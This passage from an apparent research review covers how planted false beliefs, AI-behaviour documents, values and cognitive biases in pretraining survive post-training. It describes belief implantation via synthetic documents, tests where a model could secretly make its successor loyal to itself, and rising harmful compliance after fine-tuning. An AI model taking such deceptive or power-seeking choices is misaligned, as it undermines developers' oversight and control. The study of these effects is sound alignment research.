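Researchers should plant the claim before post-training and compare the model with a matched control before and after post-training. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's runs, Gemma 2 9B chose correctly on all 300 boards before any further training, on 268 after truthful training and on 205 after false training. Without the truthful control, the whole drop of 95 boards would have looked like the effect of misinformation, although truthful training alone caused a drop of 32.

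Tests of belief should score generated answers as well as likelihoods. After 128 false statements per country, Llama 3.1 8B named the false capital for 6 of 12 countries when asked for just the city, and for 11 of 12 when asked for a sentence. In 10 of these 17 false replies, the true capital had a higher likelihood than the false one, so a test that used only likelihoods would have counted them as correct.

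**Indirect uses** should include tasks where the claim matters but the prompt doesn't mention it, along with attempts to talk the model out of the claim. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) shows why both are necessary. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to treat any claim inside a special tag in its prompt as its own knowledge. On some indirect questions, it used new claims almost as often as models given ordinary SDF, but it gave them up more easily than they did when users pushed back. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag raised its scores, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that training on a measure makes it harder to trust.

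*What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that SDF changed related beliefs in a 3-billion-parameter model as intended, but also changed unrelated beliefs, which should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model kept its unrelated beliefs more reliably, but the implanted belief didn't always affect its answers to related questions.

Finally, researchers need **several training runs with different seeds**, because asking one model more questions doesn't show how much the outcome varies between runs. In the bushfire experiment, the three models trained on misleading posts asserted arson arrests in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers, an average of 5 with a standard error of about 1.7. If post-training lowered the average to 3, a test with three runs could easily miss the change. Halving the standard error would take about 12 runs with the same spread.

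## Attitudes and biases learned from pretraining text

Pretraining can teach a model claims it can state, such as a planted claim about a brand or a mountain. It can also give the model dispositions, which show only in its choices. For example, a model subject to the framing effect prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two are equivalent. It might do this even if it can explain the equivalence. Researchers can't identify a disposition by asking about it directly, so they compare a model's choices across many prompts.

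Evidence that post-training preserves facts may not apply to general tendencies, such as attitudes and biases. Few post-training examples mention Canberra, so most don't directly affect what the model says about Australia's capital. But nearly every example shows an assistant choosing how to respond, so thousands of them can push a tendency in the same direction. A tendency learned from millions of documents may still be harder to change than a single association. It is also harder to tell whether post-training has erased a tendency, because there is no original passage to test whether the model can complete.

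### Text about how AI systems behave

*Alignment Pretraining* tests whether models behave like the AI systems described in their training data. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of selected material in a final stage called midtraining. For one model, they removed text about AI using a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. For others, they added synthetic articles, papers and stories about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The AI made the acceptable ("aligned") choice in the documents for some of these models and the harmful ("misaligned") choice in the documents for the rest.

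The test has 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The score is how often a model prefers the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt, half of them with the options reversed. The researchers wrote documents about the situations in 2,671 of the questions and none about the other 1,503.

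Every model then received the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs. The table shows results for the questions with matching documents, using a prompt that identified the model as an AI. The retention ratios use the unfiltered model as the control.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, base model | Misaligned choices after post-training | Retention ratio |
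|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% | |
| Removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 70% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 81% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% | 54% |
| Aligned documents in the last 1% of training | 0.9% | 14.4% | 61% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | reversed |
| Misaligned documents in the last 1% of training | 73.5% | 47.5% | 23% |

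Including aligned documents throughout pretraining lowered the score by 35.5 points before post-training and 28.6 points after it, so about 81% of the effect remained. When the prompt to the post-trained models didn't mention AI, 61% remained. On the questions without matching documents, 87% remained, so the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

Guessing would give a score of 50%, so the model trained on ordinary web text had only a weak preference. The aligned documents mostly created a preference where there had been little. The researchers trained one model per condition and had no matched control. Their post-training safety data dealt mainly with misuse, such as dangerous requests, rather than the deception and power-seeking in the test, so it did little to counter what the models had learned from the documents.

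After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. This reduction didn't appear when the documents came late. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target, but nobody has tested this explanation. Still, a model can be trained on millions of accounts of AI systems behaving badly without becoming more likely to behave that way after post-training.

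The base models also differed on a questionnaire about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of those differences.

### The argument that models spring back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a post-trained model tends to return to the behavior it learned in pretraining, a property they call elasticity. They start from the fact that training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress that text. With base-2 logarithms, the pretraining penalty for a token equals the number of bits needed to store it, so a token to which the model assigns a probability of 1/8 takes three bits.

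They then imagine a model of limited size compressing a large pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset and a tiny amount of new data. If k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data, they prove that, as the new data grows,

change in compression of alignment data ≈ constant · k · change in compression of pretraining data

They compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on them puts the same force on both, but the weaker one stretches further. For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, with the SFT data as the alignment dataset, k is about 1,700, so the model's fit to the SFT data should worsen on the order of 1,700 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text.

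The theorem is a weaker guide to real training than the analogy suggests. It describes a model trained on all three datasets together, but developers train on them one after another, so the latest data may have extra influence. It also compares two rates without showing that either is large. In the proof, the rate for the alignment data is roughly proportional to 1/k, so a larger pretraining dataset makes both changes smaller.

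Ji and colleagues tested whether models resist alignment. They saved three versions of a model during SFT, then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones (forward) and later versions on the answers of earlier ones (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. For the first two versions of Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward, but some other gaps were below 0.001. The two directions also used different answers as training text, and some answers may simply be easier to predict.

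In the other experiment, the researchers looked for a rebound by training Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. The models trained on the largest number of positive or safe examples lost that behavior fastest. The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. Training on negative film reviews first gave similar results in reverse, so the rebound isn't specifically toward bad behavior.

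In all these tests, though, the second round of training taught the opposite of the first, so a fall in the score could reflect the model returning to its pretrained behavior, learning the new examples, or both.

### Further training on harmless material

*Alignment Pretraining* avoids this problem in one test. The researchers trained their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, none of it meant to change the models' values. Misalignment rates stayed roughly where they were after post-training and didn't return to those of the base models.

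For several of the models, this is weak evidence against elasticity, because post-training had changed them little and there was little to reverse. In the model trained on ordinary web text, post-training had lowered the rate only from 44.7% to 41.0%. The model trained on misaligned documents throughout is a better test, since its rate had fallen from 50.8% to 26.8%. The lasting effect of the aligned documents doesn't contradict Ji and colleagues, because those documents were part of pretraining, and elasticity predicts that such effects last.

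The harmless material was also familiar to the models. They had already seen the multiple-choice questions, and the Python exercises came from Olmo 3's post-training data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that examples far from a model's own predictions cause most of the reversion, so familiar examples should cause little.

The variety of the earlier post-training may matter as well. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, separate the effect of each SFT step into a push from the new data and a rebound that depends only on the model's current state. In their simplest case, and leaving out a common factor, the rebound is

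−S · N_aligned + (1 − S) · N_misaligned

where S is the probability of an aligned answer. N measures how narrow each kind of answer is, as the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible next tokens. It is 1 if the next token is always the same and 0.1 if ten are equally likely. Suppose 90% of answers are aligned and N_misaligned is 0.1. If every aligned answer starts with the same word, the rebound at that word is −0.89. If they start with ten different words equally often, it is only −0.08. When most answers are misaligned, the rebound usually pushes the other way.

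To test this, Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on safe answers that ranged from a fixed template to many styles, then on ordinary Alpaca instructions. Although the models started from the same safety rate, those trained on less varied answers became unsafe faster. Harmless training can therefore cause a rebound, but the theory predicts a weak one after varied post-training, such as the more than two million varied conversations used to train the models in *Alignment Pretraining*.

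A model whose behavior has returned to its original level may still differ from one that never had the training. After a reversal, Huang and colleagues trained models on the first kind of data again. Models that had spent longer on it the first time relearned it faster, even though all the models started this stage with scores close to the original. Elasticity alone doesn't explain this. The earlier training had evidently left a trace in the weights, as in the relearning tests for facts.

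### When a value fades

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that learned attitudes persisted much less. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents that linked concern for animals to good outcomes, and trained another copy on questions and answers with a similar message. On a test of reasoning about animal welfare, the model trained on documents scored 76.8% and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%. After further training on 2,500 unrelated instruction examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%.

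The documents' advantage disappeared, but this doesn't show that the value did, because both copies had learned it. Their scores rose between the last two tests. The fall from 76.8% to 47.9% is better evidence of a loss. Brazilek and Tidmarsh added the documents to a model that was already an assistant, and they suggest that this difference in the order of training explains why *Alignment Pretraining* found more persistence. Nutter and colleagues also found that the same documents had different effects before and after post-training, though they didn't test how long those effects lasted.

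A larger experiment supports teaching values early. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. They inserted first-person reflections, averaging 53 tokens, into about 10% of the documents. In each reflection, the preceding text was judged by a written list of values, which they call a constitution. They included the reflections throughout pretraining for one model and only in midtraining for another. They then trained all the models with SFT on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant reflected in the same way.

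The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections, such as whether to report faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug. The model that read the reflections throughout chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the model that read them late. The late model did no better than one that never read them. For models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the difference between reading throughout and reading late was only about 4 points. In *Alignment Pretraining*, late documents worked almost as well as early ones. Its documents described AI systems in situations much like those in the test, and how to act in such situations may be easier to learn late than a general set of values.

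The early reflections gave the model an advantage on the dilemmas only when post-training used the same reflective style, not when it used ordinary answers to the same prompts. This resembles loss of access, since a model may have learned a disposition in pretraining that a particular kind of post-training fails to bring out.

Minder and colleagues also trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Scores for values fell in every model, but models trained on the reflections from the start still scored higher than the others. Part of the drop may be due to format, because the models could no longer answer with a single letter and the researchers had to begin the answer for them. Compliance with harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early training on reflections did not clearly limit the increase. Adding 3,000 safety examples from post-training to the chemistry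 data largely prevented both the drop in value scores and the rise in harmful compliance.

### Where cognitive biases come from

Cognitive biases such as the framing effect are harder to trace because nobody plants them on purpose. To find their origin, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped instruction datasets between two base models. They tuned both OLMo 7B and T5 11B on Tulu 2, which OLMo's developers had used, and on Flan, which T5's developers had used. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds.

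They tested 32 biases, using pairs of prompts that differ in one element. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked the model what share of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking whether the share should be more than 74%. The bias score is the normalized difference between the two answers. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive if the model's answer shifts in the direction people's answers tend to.

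Each model's scores form a profile of 32 numbers. The average distance between profiles was 1.18 for models with the same base and 1.33 for models with different bases. It was 1.24 for models with the same instruction data and 1.28 for models with different instruction data. Models therefore resembled others with the same base more than others with the same instruction data, and Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. The groups still overlap a good deal, since even the gap between same-base and different-base models is only about 12%.

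OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so models with the same base have more in common than their pretraining text. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are more alike, and the same pattern appeared in versions of them that other developers had tuned on Tulu 2 or another dataset, ShareGPT.

The base models didn't necessarily display these biases already. On one test of whether believable conclusions sway a model's judgment of logic, instruction tuning moved T5's score from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining creates latent biases, which instruction tuning brings out. The base models may also have scored near zero because they answered such questions poorly. Either way, the effect before post-training was too small to calculate a meaningful retention ratio.

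### Less like people

Post-training can also move models away from human behavior. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) assembled records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. It gave models the transcript of each session and measured the probability they assigned to the participant's next response.

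In almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version did. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. These differences are small but have grown from 0.02 for instruction-tuned Qwen2 models to 0.16 for Qwen3.5. The differences were largest in experiments on language and reasoning.

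A model could do worse on this measure just by becoming more certain. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. A model that gives those probabilities has an average penalty of 0.67, while one that gives A 95% has a penalty of 1.23, although both rank A first. But the post-trained models' top choices also matched people's less often, so greater certainty can't fully explain their worse scores.

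Binz and colleagues suggest that reasoning training, which rewards correct answers, may overwrite human heuristics and biases that base models learned. They measured only the models' predictions, so the tendencies might still be in the weights. Not all post-training has this effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from earlier psychology experiments, predicted people better after fine-tuning, by 0.28 standard deviations, even on tasks it had not trained on.

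These results are compatible with those of Itzhak and colleagues, who compared tuned models with each other, while Binz and colleagues compared tuned models with their base models. Post-training could make all the models tuned from one base less human-like and still leave them more similar to each other than to models tuned from a different base.
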